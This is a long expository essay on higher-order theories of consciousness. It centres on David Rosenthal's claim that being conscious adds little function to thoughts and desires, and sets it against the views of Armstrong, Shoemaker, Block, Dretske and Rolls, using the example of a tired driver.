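# Higher-order theories of consciousness and the claim that being conscious adds little to what a mental state does

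## When a mental state counts as conscious, and what an added function would be

Higher-order theories of consciousness try to explain what makes a mental state, such as a perception, thought or desire, conscious. They share the idea that a state is conscious when the person in it is aware of being in it. The philosopher David Rosenthal, of the City University of New York, has defended a leading version since the 1980s. He also claims that people gain little or nothing from their thoughts and desires being conscious. Thoughts and desires are useful, but in his view they would be about as useful if they were unconscious.

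*Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (Rosenthal, 2026) recounts that until the late nineteenth century most philosophers took every mental state to be conscious, so an account of what makes a state mental would also have explained why it is conscious. Leibniz was an exception. He allowed for unconscious perceptions and held that conscious ones are accompanied by a further awareness of them, which he called apperception. In 1874 Franz Brentano still held that all mental states are conscious, but he denied that the idea of an unconscious one was contradictory. Only after people accepted that the same kind of state can occur consciously or unconsciously could they readily ask what the difference consists in and whether being conscious serves any function. David Armstrong introduced the modern form of higher-order theory in 1968, followed by Rosenthal in 1986 and Peter Carruthers in 1996.

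### The driver at the red light

A tired man is driving home with his mind on other things. The light ahead turns red, he brakes, and the car stops at the line. A few seconds later he finds himself sitting in front of a red light and realises that he must have seen it. (Armstrong used a similar case, of a driver who "comes to" after miles on automatic pilot.)

In *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025) distinguish three uses of the word "conscious". The driver is awake and responsive to what reaches his senses, which is creature consciousness, a property of the whole organism that he would lose under anaesthesia or in a coma. He is also conscious *of* the red light, since he sees it and brakes because of it. Rosenthal and Weisberg call this transitive consciousness, because the word takes a grammatical object, and they allow that a person can be conscious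 of a thing either by perceiving it or by having a thought about it as present. But his seeing of the light lacks state consciousness, the property a mental state has when it occurs consciously rather than unconsciously. Being awake does not guarantee state consciousness. Rosenthal and Weisberg think it possible that lizards and frogs are awake and perceive things without any of their mental states ever being conscious.

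The phrase "conscious of" can be confusing. People say that a mouse is conscious of the cat outside its hole, meaning that it perceives the cat and therefore stays in, but this leaves open whether the perception itself has to be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* points out that one has to choose, and suggests dropping the phrase to avoid confusion. Rosenthal cannot drop it, because his account of state consciousness depends on a creature being able to be conscious of something through a state that is not itself conscious.

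### Seeing without knowing it

The example of the driver proves little on its own, because he may have seen the light consciously and immediately forgotten it. The evidence that perception can occur unconsciously comes mainly from clinical and laboratory studies.

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Patients report that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when experimenters ask them to guess whether an X or an O is there, or whether a grating is horizontal or vertical, they guess remarkably well. They can reach for objects in the blind region with about 80% of normal accuracy or better, and can even catch a ball thrown from that side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a patient known as D.F., whose brain damage has left her unable to recognise shapes. She does no better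 than chance at stating the orientation of a slot, but is almost normal at posting a letter through it.

Masked priming produces something comparable in people with healthy brains. An experimenter flashes a word very briefly and follows it at once with a pattern, the mask, so that the subject reports having seen no word. The word still influences what the subject does next. Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, describes a version by the psychologist Larry Jacoby in which subjects get a word such as "reason", then the stem "rea–", which they are told to complete with any *other* word. Those who saw the word consciously mostly manage this, but those who got it masked tend to write "reason" despite the instruction. Defenders of a function for consciousness have relied on this result because it suggests that people may need to know they have seen a word to leave it out.

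One can accept all this and still deny that anything *mental* happened unconsciously, as the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad did in the written discussion of Rosenthal's talk *Does Consciousness Have any Utility?* (2012). Harnad held that a state is mental only if somebody feels it, so whatever guides the blindsight patient's hand is an internal state no more mental than a toaster's. Rosenthal answered that a state is mental if it has sensory qualities, or if it has content together with an attitude to that content, such as believing or wanting. He asked what would be different in the world, apart from the use of words, if Harnad were right. Adopting Harnad's vocabulary would still leave the question about function, because one could ask what the felt version of a state does that the unfelt version does not.

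### The transitivity principle

If someone said he was in pain but completely unaware of being in pain, most people would not call his state a conscious pain. Higher-order theorists start from this observation and hold that a mental state is conscious only if one is in some suitable way aware of being in it. They call this the transitivity principle. Rosenthal now presents it as a commonsense way of identifying what a theory of consciousness has to explain. In his view, the theory itself begins only when one specifies what the awareness is.

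The awareness must be "suitable" because some ways of becoming aware of a mental state do not make it conscious. The driver becomes aware that he saw the light, but only by inferring it from the stopped car and the red light, so his earlier seeing remains unconscious. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) describe a man who learns from a trusted friend that he is jealous, but whose jealousy may remain unconscious. They conclude that the awareness must seem direct to the person who has it, even if it in fact rests on an inference the person does not notice. They add that it must be an awareness of *oneself* as being in the state. A passenger who could somehow sense the driver's perceptions would not make them conscious by doing so.

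The principle explains state consciousness by transitive consciousness. This can sound like explaining being conscious by being conscious, but it isn't circular, because a person can be conscious of something through a state that is not itself conscious. The driver was conscious of the light through such a state. The explanation would be circular if only a conscious perception could make someone conscious of something, as the mouse example tempts some people to insist.

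A more serious objection is that the principle picks out the wrong thing. Many philosophers call a state conscious when there is "something it is like" to be in it, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, and Daniel Stoljar has argued that this has no obvious connection with being aware of one's states. Stoljar's analysis requires that being in the state makes the person feel a certain way. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that unconscious anxiety can do this by darkening someone's whole mood, yet it is not a conscious state. That reply will not satisfy everyone, because Stoljar's analysis requires the state's own nature to fix how the person feels, and one could say that the mood is only a further effect of the anxiety. The disagreement limits what Rosenthal's claim about function can establish, because the claim concerns consciousness as the transitivity principle describes it. A reader who means something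 else by "consciousness" could accept the claim in full and still think that feeling is useful.

### The higher-order thought

Rosenthal holds that the awareness is a thought that one is in the first-order state (the perception or desire directed at the world or the body). This thought is distinct from the first-order state and occurs at roughly the same time. A driver who consciously sees a red light has the perception and also a thought that he is seeing a red light, whereas the tired driver had only the perception. Among other higher-order theorists, Armstrong took the awareness to be a kind of inner perception, and Carruthers has argued that a disposition to have the higher-order thought is enough.

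People do not notice higher-order thoughts accompanying everything they see, and Rosenthal does not expect them to. A higher-order thought is a mental state like any other, so by the transitivity principle it is conscious only if the person is aware of having it, which would require a third-order thought about the second-order one. Third-order thoughts are rare and occur in introspection, when the driver shifts his attention from the road to his own seeing. In ordinary conscious vision, the driver has the higher-order thought, but it is unconscious and his attention is on the light.

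If a higher-order thought had to be conscious to make its target conscious, it would need a conscious third-order thought, which would need a conscious fourth-order thought, and so on without end. Rosenthal stops this regress at the second step by holding that an unconscious thought is enough to make a person aware of what it is about. The same premise kept the transitivity principle from being circular, so anyone who rejects the premise can object both that the principle is circular and that the theory leads to a regress.

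Introspection seldom reveals higher-order thoughts, so the reasons for believing in them have to be indirect. One of Rosenthal's arguments is based on what people can report. Someone who reports seeing a red light is asserting that they see it, and an assertion expresses a thought with the same content, here the thought that they are seeing a red light. People can make such reports about their conscious states without any inference they notice, but not about their unconscious ones. Rosenthal explains this difference by proposing that only the conscious states are accompanied by higher-order thoughts.

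### Rivals for whom the question hardly arises

First-order theorists try to explain state consciousness without appealing to awareness of the state. In Fred Dretske's version, a state is conscious if being in it makes one conscious of something, so the tired driver's perception of the light would count as conscious simply because it was a perception of the light. Rosenthal objects that the perception in blindsight and masked priming would then count as conscious too.

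According to the global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, a state is conscious when the mind broadcasts its content to many systems at once, so that it can guide reasoning, speech and flexible action. The tired driver's perception guided his foot but apparently influenced little else. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, object that many unconscious beliefs and desires have this kind of wide influence, while a conscious glimpse of something at the edge of vision may have almost none.

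Dretske's and Baars's theories both give consciousness an obvious use, more or less by definition. For Dretske, it is useful because being aware of one's surroundings is useful, and for Baars, because having information widely available is. A higher-order theorist cannot argue this way. If the same perception can occur with or without awareness of it, the theorist has to explain what the awareness contributes.

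### What would count as an added function

For Rosenthal, a function is something that tends to benefit the organism, and the added function of consciousness is the stable benefit, if there is one, that a state provides because it is conscious, beyond what it does anyway. To find it, one would have to compare the tired driver with a second driver who sees the light just as sharply, wants to stop just as strongly, and differs only in being aware of seeing the light and wanting to stop. This comparison is hard to make because a real driver who knows that he is seeing a red light is usually also less tired and paying more attention. He will very likely brake sooner, but that benefit counts as an added function only if the awareness itself produced it.

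Rosenthal complains that other writers often make an easier comparison. Some point to the undisputed advantages of being awake, which are advantages of creature consciousness. Others assume that mental states, or at least sensory ones, are always conscious, and so credit consciousness with everything those states do. He argues that even when a state is conscious, one has to separate the effects of its content from the effects of its owner's being aware of it.

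His 2008 argument covers only states such as thoughts, desires and intentions. It leaves out perception, which he says needs separate treatment. Strictly, then, the argument applies to the driver's wish to stop but not to his seeing the light. In the 2012 talk he kept this restriction but said that similar considerations apply to perceiving, sensing and feeling.

The statement that being conscious "adds little" to a state can mean any of three things:

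- Being conscious has no added function. Awareness of wanting to stop brings the driver no stable benefit.
- Being conscious gives the first-order state no new causal powers. The driver's wish to stop can cause nothing, when it is conscious, that it could not have caused unconsciously.
- Being conscious has no effects whatever. Nothing in the driver's mind or behaviour happens because he is aware of wanting to stop.

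If awareness of a wish had no effects, it could have no function and could give the wish no new powers. But awareness can have effects without having a function. A driver who is aware of wanting to stop may mention it to his passenger or be irritated by it, even if these effects do him no regular good. Awareness could also be useful without giving the wish new powers, because the higher-order thought is a separate state and might do something useful itself while the wish works exactly as before.

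Rosenthal asserts that a state's being conscious adds no function, or none of any significance. He allows that being conscious may contribute to what a state can cause, and he explicitly rejects epiphenomenalism, the claim that consciousness has no effects. He writes that its effects are "too small, varied, or neutral" in their benefit to the organism to add up to a function. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) reports that Rosenthal admits only an "insignificant causal role" for state consciousness. That is close to his view, but an effect can be neutral or irregular in its benefits without being small.

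The qualification "significant" makes the claim harder to refute than it first appears. At the end of the 2008 paper, Rosenthal writes that consciousness adds "little if any benefit" to rational thinking, intentional action and complex reasoning, so a slight or occasional advantage would not count against the claim. A counterexample would have to be a regular and sizeable benefit that comes from the awareness, not from the state's content or the attention that usually accompanies awareness. Rosenthal gives no figure for how large the benefit must be.

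## From Armstrong's case for self-monitoring to Dretske's complaint, 1968 to 1997

Armstrong's higher-order theory of 1968 gave consciousness a function. As Weisberg and Rosenthal describe it, he took awareness of one's own mental states to be a directed scanning of the mind, much as perception is of the surroundings. Perception helps people guide what they do. A driver, for example, stays in his lane because he sees where the car is and corrects it. Armstrong thought that purposive thinking needs guidance too, and that a person can guide it only if he is aware of what he is thinking and wanting.

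Suppose the tired driver finds the bridge on his way home closed. He thinks of two other routes, one longer and one with a toll, and takes the longer one because he has no money on him. According to Rosenthal, Armstrong held that solving a problem like this requires consciously considering several responses and consciously choosing the one that best suits one's goals, so "any animal that solves problems mentally must" be aware of the states involved.

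This moves quickly at one point. To compare two routes, the driver needs thoughts about the routes. Armstrong needs him to be aware of those thoughts as well, and the analogy with steering supports this only if thoughts cannot keep one another in order without being watched. (Rosenthal's later reply is that they can.)

Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1996 that a rational person needs beliefs about his own beliefs, an argument Rosenthal also sets out. For Shoemaker, an action is rational if the beliefs and desires that cause it jointly represent it as rational. Likewise, beliefs and desires are rational only if the person has second-order beliefs and desires that help to cause them and represent them as rational. For example, people want their plans to be consistent, and this desire combines with their beliefs about what they currently think to influence what they go on to think.

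The need looks greatest when someone has to change his mind. The driver believes the bridge is open and then reads a sign that it is closed. His first belief gives him a reason to head for the bridge, but no reason to drop the belief itself. Shoemaker writes that the "one thing" first-order beliefs and desires do not rationalise is a change in those same beliefs and desires. On his account, the driver must also believe that he holds two beliefs that can't both be true, and want not to hold both.

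Second-order beliefs can be irrational too, so by this reasoning they would seem to need third-order beliefs to correct them, and it is hard to see where this would stop. Shoemaker also did not say that second-order beliefs make first-order states conscious. Rosenthal links these beliefs to consciousness by observing that they give people knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, and that the beliefs and desires people know they have are normally conscious. But the man whose friend convinces him that he is jealous can start correcting his jealousy while it remains unconscious. So even if Shoemaker is right, the benefit may come from the second-order belief whether or not that belief makes anything conscious.

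### What Rosenthal took away in 1986

Anyone who thinks that all mental states are conscious can easily explain what consciousness is for. Thoughts help people work out what to do, and pains make them protect their injuries. If thoughts and pains are always conscious, one can say that consciousness has these functions.

Rosenthal (1986), in *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, rejected the assumption behind this answer, mainly because he thought it made consciousness impossible to explain. On the definition of the mental he calls Cartesian, a state is mental because it is conscious. On another, which he associates with Aristotle and later relied on against Harnad, a state is mental because of its content or sensory quality. He argued that only something mental could explain consciousness, so the Cartesian definition makes any explanation circular. With the other definition, one can first explain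 what makes a state mental and then, separately, what makes it conscious.

Rosenthal argues that beliefs, desires and emotions that people do not notice must be actual mental states, at least while they are affecting what people do or consciously think about, as they often strongly do. He is answering the Cartesian, who can call beliefs that nobody is currently thinking about mere dispositions, which become actual mental states only when they enter the stream of consciousness. Rosenthal adds that one can detect an unconscious state by its causal connections with stimuli, behaviour and other mental states, which is roughly how one would recognise another person's conscious state too.

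An unconscious belief thus keeps its content, and an unconscious ache keeps its painful quality. If much of what these states do depends on content and quality, one cannot credit consciousness with everything that conscious states do. One has to find something that a belief does only when it is conscious.

Rosenthal's 1986 theory does include one such effect. He proposed that a conscious state is one that *causes* a higher-order thought about itself, so a conscious wish to stop has an effect that the unconscious wish lacks. But on this proposal, for the wish to be conscious is just for it to cause that thought, so causing the thought can't also be what makes being conscious useful, unless the thought goes on to do some good. This removes one common reason for assuming that consciousness must be useful, though it doesn't show that consciousness is useless.

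### Access consciousness and the thirsty patient

One can also give consciousness a function by definition. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) calls a state access-conscious when its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Meeting all three conditions is sufficient, but Block doesn't require the one about speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. He admits that he can't define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing and having pains.

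The function of access consciousness follows from its definition. A content is access conscious if it is available for reasoning and rational action, so it can help with both. Block worried that people transfer this obvious function to experience.

Block's main example comes from blindsight. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field. (Block accepts the example, although such patients probably can't make out a glass.) Several writers reasoned that the patient has the information but isn't conscious of it and doesn't use it to get what he wants, so consciousness must enable people to use information rationally. Block replied that the patient lacks both phenomenal and access consciousness. His failure to use the information is itself a lack of access consciousness, and it doesn't show whether the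 missing experience played any part. Block sees nothing wrong with proposing that it did, but he thinks it is a fallacy to treat the patient's failure as proof.

To separate access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself. Without an experimenter asking him to guess, he simply knows that there is a horizontal line in his blind field, although he doesn't see it, much as the solution to a problem can suddenly occur to someone. His perceptual information would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious, so he could apparently reason about the line without experiencing it. But no such patients seem to exist. Block finds their absence striking and takes it to be the real basis for the inference he criticises, which he describes as substantially confused but also substantially right. He illustrates phenomenal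 consciousness without access with someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. Block thinks this person was experiencing the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

By a conscious state, Rosenthal means one that a person is aware of being in, and this awareness also differs from access. The driver's belief that the bridge is closed could be poised to guide his choice of route while he is unaware of having it. So Block's warning also applies to anyone who wants to use access to find a function for higher-order awareness. Rosenthal counts Block among those who assume that sensations are always conscious and therefore credit consciousness with everything a sensation does.

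### Dretske and the uncle

Fred Dretske objected that higher-order theories give consciousness no function. *What Good is Consciousness?* (Dretske 1997) begins with a remark by Martin Davies and Glyn Humphreys that if consciousness makes no causal difference, psychological theory need not be concerned with it. Dretske endorsed the underlying principle that if a property makes no difference to what a thing does, it explains nothing that the thing does. Dretske was an uncle, for example, but being one did not enable him to do anything he couldn't have done otherwise, so a psychologist explaining his behaviour could ignore it.

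Applied to higher-order theories, the complaint runs as follows:

1. A conscious state differs from an unconscious state of the same kind only in that its owner is aware of it.
2. Being the object of someone's awareness does not add to what a thing can do. (A bridge carries no more weight because a driver is thinking about it.)
3. So a state can do nothing when it is conscious that it could not do when it was unconscious.
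4. A property that adds nothing to what a thing can do explains nothing that the thing does.
5. So a state's being conscious explains nothing that the state does.

The second premise seems to survive the objection that awareness sometimes changes its object. A man who notices that he is angry may calm down, but it is his noticing that acts on the anger. The anger itself has gained no new power from being noticed.

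Dretske's complaint supports the claim that being conscious gives a first-order state no new causal powers, but it doesn't show that a person's awareness of the state has no effects. Dretske himself distinguishes being an uncle from *believing* that one is an uncle. The belief can have plenty of effects, such as making a man buy birthday presents. A higher-order thought is more like the belief than like the fact of being an uncle, because it is a state of the person's mind and can have effects of its own.

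A higher-order theorist can respond by looking for something useful that the higher-order awareness does, as Carruthers has. Another response is to agree that being conscious adds little but deny that this is an objection, roughly as Rosenthal did in 2008. Dretske did neither, because he rejected the first premise.

### Conscious of a state, or conscious with it

In Dretske's view, we are conscious *with* our conscious states and not, in general, conscious *of* them. Silby (1998), in *Dretske's Alternative to HOT Theories of Consciousness*, explains the 1993 version of this proposal with a cat that sees a dog. The cat is aware of the dog, and it seems odd to require that it also be aware of its experience of the dog for that experience to be conscious. If conscious states are the ones that make an animal aware of things, their use is obvious, because without them the animal could not see,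 hear or smell anything around it.

Dretske also argued that people can have two different conscious experiences without being aware of the difference. He presented two pictures of scattered spots, identical except that one had an extra spot. Most people look at both and notice no difference. Dretske held that they nevertheless see the extra spot, so their two experiences differ although they don't know it. He distinguished awareness of an object, which they have, from awareness of a fact about it, which they lack. A higher-order theorist can accept this much, however, since someone might be aware of seeing each picture without being aware that the two experiences differ.

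Daniel Dennett doubted even that people see the extra spot. He argued that being able to see it doesn't show that they did, and that information that reaches the visual cortex but goes unused there registers only as it would in a video camera that is not recording. Silby thinks this understates what happens. A guest at a party who has been ignoring the conversations behind him will often catch his own name, so some part of his brain must have been processing them. That is a fair point about processing, but Dretske's argument requires that the guest was consciously hearing the conversations before his name came up, and the example leaves that open.

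Dretske's view gets better support from what happens when people try to examine their own experience. Someone who tries to concentrate on his experience of a ripe tomato's colour, and not on the colour itself, usually ends up looking harder at the tomato. In *Natural theories of consciousness*, Carruthers regards this as perhaps the main point in favour of first-order theories such as those in Dretske's and Michael Tye's 1995 books. Dretske and Tye tried to explain everything in an experience by what it represents. They took an experience to be conscious if it is poised to influence beliefs and practical reasoning in a way that guides behaviour.

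But Carruthers points out that unconscious perceptions seem to meet this condition too. The tired driver's perception of the red light was poised to guide his behaviour, and it did make him brake. A first-order theorist can reply that only certain kinds of influence count. Robert Kirk required the perception to reach the highest level of decision-making, but Carruthers finds it mysterious that the same content should acquire a "feel" just by arriving there. Or the theorist can say, with Tye, that the driver's experience was conscious but concealed from him. Seeing the light would then have felt like something to the driver, though he was unaware of the feeling. Carruthers considers this highly counter-intuitive, and most people would probably agree.

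Blindsight and masked priming raise the same difficulty, which also affects Dretske's account of the function of consciousness. By his own principle, consciousness is useful only if conscious things differ causally from unconscious ones. If every perception is conscious because it makes the perceiver aware of something, there are no unconscious perceptions to compare with conscious ones. Dretske has given a good reason to think that perceiving is useful, but Rosenthal never disputed that.

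### Perceptions as reasons

In 2006 Dretske changed the account to allow for unconscious perception. The university lecture *Mind and Reality* reproduces his definitions. Roughly, a person perceives a thing if he takes in information about it through "accredited receptor systems" and the information is available to guide what he does. The requirement about receptors rules out cases like an allergic reaction to ragweed, which carries information about ragweed but isn't a way of perceiving it. The person is *aware* of the thing if the information is also available to him as a justification for doing what he wants to do.

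A blindsight patient who correctly guesses "vertical" has perceived the line, because information about it guided his answer. But he can't give the fact that the line is vertical as his reason for that answer, and will tell the experimenter that he was guessing. Dretske can therefore say that conscious and unconscious perceptions differ in what they make possible. In the lecture, he describes the function of perceptual awareness this way: people can act without it, but it enables them to act for reasons.

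Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that Dretske concedes the point at issue with this amendment. On their reading, he now counts a perception as conscious only when the perceiver could cite it to justify doing something. People have to be aware of a perception to cite it, and the requirement that they be aware of their conscious perceptions is the transitivity principle. They conclude that a first-order theory probably cannot separate conscious from unconscious states without borrowing from higher-order theories.

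The reply is strong if a person must be able to cite the perception. It is weaker against Dretske's definition in the lecture, which requires only that information *about the thing* be available as a reason. A driver who is asked why he stopped can say "Because the light was red", which mentions the light but not his seeing it. Rosenthal can still press the point, because he and Weisberg argue that adult speakers switch so automatically between "It's raining" and "I think it's raining" that they often can't recall which they said, and that thoughts about their own thoughts best explain this ease. On that view, a driver who can say why he stopped will also be aware of what is on his mind. This argument works for people who can talk, but it gives much less reason to think that an animal must be aware of its perceptions before it can act on them for a reason, and Dretske's definition doesn't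 require the reason to be put into words.

Jacoby's task, in which people must avoid completing a stem with the word they were just shown, shows another difference between the two accounts. To leave the word out deliberately, people have to use the fact that it was shown as a reason for not writing it, so *Mind and Reality* presents the task as a close fit for Dretske's definition. Kristian Sandberg and colleagues later found that people failed almost as often when they reported a weak glimpse of the word as when they reported no experience of it. According to the transitivity principle, someone who is aware of having had a glimpse has had a conscious perception, though a vague one. But that person was not aware of the word by Dretske's definition, because they had no information about it that they could use as a reason.

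So a person can be aware of a perception that gives him no usable reason. This does not refute Rosenthal and Weisberg, who need only the claim that nobody can use a perception as a reason without being aware of it. But it means Dretske's definition sets a different and sometimes stricter test than theirs. His definition is closer to Block's access consciousness, and it gives consciousness a function in much the same way, by counting a perception as conscious only when its content is available for a useful purpose. Rosenthal can agree that this availability is useful and still ask whether the person's awareness of the perception contributes anything to that availability.

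## Rosenthal's 2008 argument that the content of a thought does the work

In 2008 Rosenthal answered that awareness contributes little, at least to thoughts and desires, because what these states do depends on what they are about. A driver who believes that the bridge is closed and wants to get home will look for another route. He does so because the belief is about the bridge and the desire is about home, and in Rosenthal's view it matters little whether he is aware of having either. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

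1. Thoughts and desires have their content whether or not they are conscious.
2. Thoughts and desires cause one another, and cause behaviour, in ways that reflect their content.
3. The rationality of thoughts and desires consists in those connections.
4. So being conscious adds little to how rational thoughts and desires are.

### Unnecessary, or of little use?

Most people have had the solution to a problem occur to them while they were busy with something else. Rosenthal thinks the best explanation is that they went on thinking about the problem unconsciously, which they could do only if their unconscious thoughts had content. He also appeals to theories on which a state's content consists at least partly in the causes and effects it tends to have. On such a theory, a state is the thought that it is raining partly because the sight of rain tends to produce it and because, together with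 a wish to stay dry, it tends to make people look for an umbrella. None of this requires the person to be aware of the thought.

The view that content consists in causal tendencies supports Rosenthal's argument less than it seems to. On that view, an unconscious thought has the same content as a conscious one only if it has much the same tendencies. Someone who suspects that being conscious changes what a thought can cause may therefore doubt that the two have quite the same content. Rosenthal can answer that only the tendencies that fix the content have to match, and conscious and unconscious beliefs probably share those. But they might still differ in their other tendencies, and those differences could give consciousness an added function.

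In a 1992 passage that the philosopher Uriah Kriegel discusses, John Searle went further and claimed that only a being that *could* have conscious states with content can have states with content at all. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* asks a related question, whether an imagined creature physically and functionally just like a person but without conscious states could have beliefs or reason. If it could not, thinking would depend on a capacity for consciousness. This would not refute the first premise for people, because they have that capacity. Searle's claim allows a person's unconscious belief to have content, and the question about added function is what that belief gains by being conscious.

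To illustrate the second premise, Rosenthal describes how a thought about a favourite food may cause a desire to eat some, and then thoughts about where to get it. He argues that thoughts and desires could not play their part in a creature's life unless they affected one another in ways that fit their contents, and he concludes that they will be largely rational. But one state can cause another because of its content even when the connection is not rational. The thought of the closed bridge may remind the driver of a holiday in Venice, and his wish that the bridge were open may lead him to believe that it is. Rosenthal claims only that causal connections must reflect rational ones "to some extent", which leaves plenty of irrationality that awareness might be able to reduce.

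The third premise is plausible as an account of what rationality is. Whether the driver has chosen his route rationally depends on how the choice fits his beliefs about the roads and his wish to get home. But the conclusion is about what *helps* people to be rational. Awareness of their thoughts could help people think more rationally without being part of what makes those thoughts rational. Similarly, a spirit level helps bricklayers build straighter walls, though a wall's straightness is just a matter of where its bricks are.

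The premises show that thoughts and desires can be rational without being conscious, but not that they would be nearly as rational. Rosenthal is fairly careful about this, since he writes that "we have no reason to think" that being conscious contributes much. In the discussion of his 2012 talk, he said that because content occurs without consciousness, one may suspect that consciousness plays no role in processes that rely on content. To get from "unnecessary" to "adds little", he has to show that each benefit other people have proposed is slight or comes from something else. He spends much of the 2008 paper doing this.

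The second premise also applies to higher-order thoughts, because they have content too. A driver who thinks he holds two incompatible beliefs, and who wants to be consistent, should tend to try to resolve the conflict. On Rosenthal's theory, any effect of a higher-order thought counts as an effect of the first-order state's being conscious. If a thought's content produces its effects, the question is whether the content of higher-order thoughts also has useful effects, and whether first-order states would have had the same effects without them.

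### Rational thought without supervision

Rosenthal traces Armstrong's case for self-monitoring to the idea that people perceive their own thoughts. On Armstrong's view, a thinker looks over his thoughts and picks one, much as a carpenter does with his tools. Rosenthal replies that people seldom if ever treat their thoughts this way. When a driver thinks that the bridge is closed, that thought brings the toll road to mind, and the thought of the toll reminds him that he has no money. Each thought causes the next because of its content. The driver may be aware of how sensibly one thought follows another, but Rosenthal sees no independent reason to believe that this awareness directs the sequence.

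Shoemaker argued that people need beliefs about their beliefs to change their minds. Rosenthal answers that people often correct their reasoning without consciously monitoring it. They rarely go back over the steps consciously, and doing so is usually slow and awkward. He cites Dijksterhuis's reports that people make some complex choices better without conscious deliberation. He also cites Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people are often wrong about which thoughts led to their preferences, which suggests to him that the awareness wasn't guiding the choice.

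His theoretical reply is that incompatible beliefs compete. According to Rosenthal, when the sign contradicts the driver's belief that the bridge is open, the belief with the stronger causal ties to the driver's other beliefs and desires prevails, and the driver needs no higher-order state to resolve the conflict.

This explains how beliefs change, but not why they should change for the better. Suppose the driver has crossed the bridge every day for ten years. His belief that it is open has far more ties to his plans and habits than his new belief, from a road sign, that it is closed. If he always kept the belief with more ties, he would ignore the sign and drive on to the river. Rosenthal has to assume that the ties that decide the outcome usually match the strength of the evidence. They may well do so, since most drivers believe road signs. But this is an empirical claim about how people's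 minds work, and it does not follow from beliefs having content.

### Intentional action

On Rosenthal's account, an action is intentional if it results from a volition to perform it, which is roughly a decision to do that thing now. The volition causes that particular action because of its content, and it has that content whether or not the person is aware of the volition. So people can act intentionally on unconscious volitions.

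This may be hard to accept, because intentional actions seem to come from conscious decisions. Rosenthal points out that people are introspectively aware of an action as intentional only when they are conscious of the volition behind it, so they cannot tell by introspection whether they also act on volitions they are unaware of.

Rosenthal also interprets Benjamin Libet's experiments with simple movements as showing that a volition becomes conscious only after it has started to cause the movement. He speculates that the same may hold for reasoning, with each thought causing the next before the person becomes aware of it. Even if this is right, the delay matters less for a long train of thought than for moving a finger, because the driver's awareness of his first thought could still affect his tenth even if it came too late to affect his second.

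Two psychologists had proposed more specific benefits. Daniel Wegner suggested that a conscious volition informs people that an action is their own doing. Rosenthal replies that an unconscious volition would provide the same information, so Wegner would still have to explain why it helps for the information to be conscious. Nicholas Humphrey argued that consciousness enables people to make sense of their own behaviour, and so of other people's, because they can appeal to their own beliefs and desires only if these are conscious. Rosenthal thinks the appeal comes first and the consciousness follows. When someone explains to himself why he took the toll road, he thinks about his beliefs and desires, and this makes him conscious of them.

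Rosenthal's reply to Humphrey is not enough on its own. If explaining oneself is useful, and people do it by having thoughts about their beliefs and desires, then those thoughts are useful too, whichever came first. Later in the paper, Rosenthal supplies the missing claim that people could explain themselves just as well by consciously drawing conclusions from their own behaviour. Such conclusions are thoughts about one's beliefs and desires, but they do not make those beliefs and desires conscious.

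### Executive function

Psychologists use "executive function" for processes that adjust behaviour, for example by holding back one desire so that a person can act on another. Rosenthal admits that higher-order theories make executive function a natural place to look for a benefit of being conscious. It operates on intentions and desires, so one might expect it to involve higher-order states about them.

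Rosenthal's reply is partly the one he gave to Shoemaker. A driver who wants to get home quickly but also wants to save the toll need not think about either desire to choose a route. The two desires and the driver's beliefs about the roads may simply interact to determine which route he takes.

Rosenthal argues that even if the driver's mind does monitor the conflict, this still might not make his desires conscious. They would be conscious only if the monitoring state represented *the driver* as having them. It might represent only that a state with one content conflicts with others and that a state with a different content would not.

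By 2026 Rosenthal was relying on this distinction. He writes that when a solution suddenly occurs to people, they must have unconsciously monitored the steps of their unconscious thinking for relevance. He therefore accepts that people monitor their thoughts and denies only that this has to involve the kind of awareness that makes a thought conscious. His conclusion now depends heavily on how strictly one defines that awareness. Someone with a looser definition could count the monitoring as awareness of one's thoughts and conclude that this awareness has a function.

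In the 2012 discussion, Rosenthal offered hypnosis as a possible example of unconscious executive function. People who carry out a suggestion after hypnosis often have to plan how to do it, yet they are unaware of their intention. The psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner explained this in 2007 as executive control without the higher-order thoughts that would make the intention conscious. If they are right, people can control their behaviour without being aware of their intentions, though awareness might still improve that control.

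*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* takes the opposite view of desires. In the paper's example, a man who wants to go to Hamburg next weekend can start inhibiting that desire or weighing it against his others because he is aware of it as his own. Having the conscious desire would not be enough. The paper's evidence for such self-awareness includes animals that recognise themselves in mirrors and animals that decline a memory test when they have probably forgotten the answer. These tests may show that some animals represent themselves or their own memories, but they don't show that an animal must do so to hold back a desire.

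### Rolls and the plan that failed

In *A Higher Order Syntactic Thought (HOST) Theory of Consciousness*, the Oxford neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2004) gives higher-order thoughts a more specific function. He distinguishes two routes to action. In the older route, which people share with other animals, the brain estimates the rewards and drawbacks of the available options and selects the behaviour with the greatest net reward. The other route allows people to make plans from "if … then" steps and work for rewards that come much later. Such plans require syntax, by which Rolls means a way of combining symbols that keeps track of, for example, who is to do what to whom.

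Suppose the driver, held up by the closed bridge, texts his sister. He expects her to ring his neighbour, who will then let the dog out. When he gets home, the dog has been indoors all evening. His plan has failed, but he doesn't know which step went wrong. Rolls calls this a credit assignment problem. Someone who could not think about his plan would have to change it at random until something worked. Because the driver can think about his plan, he can use what he knows about the people involved to guess that his sister never rang, and next time he can text the neighbour himself.

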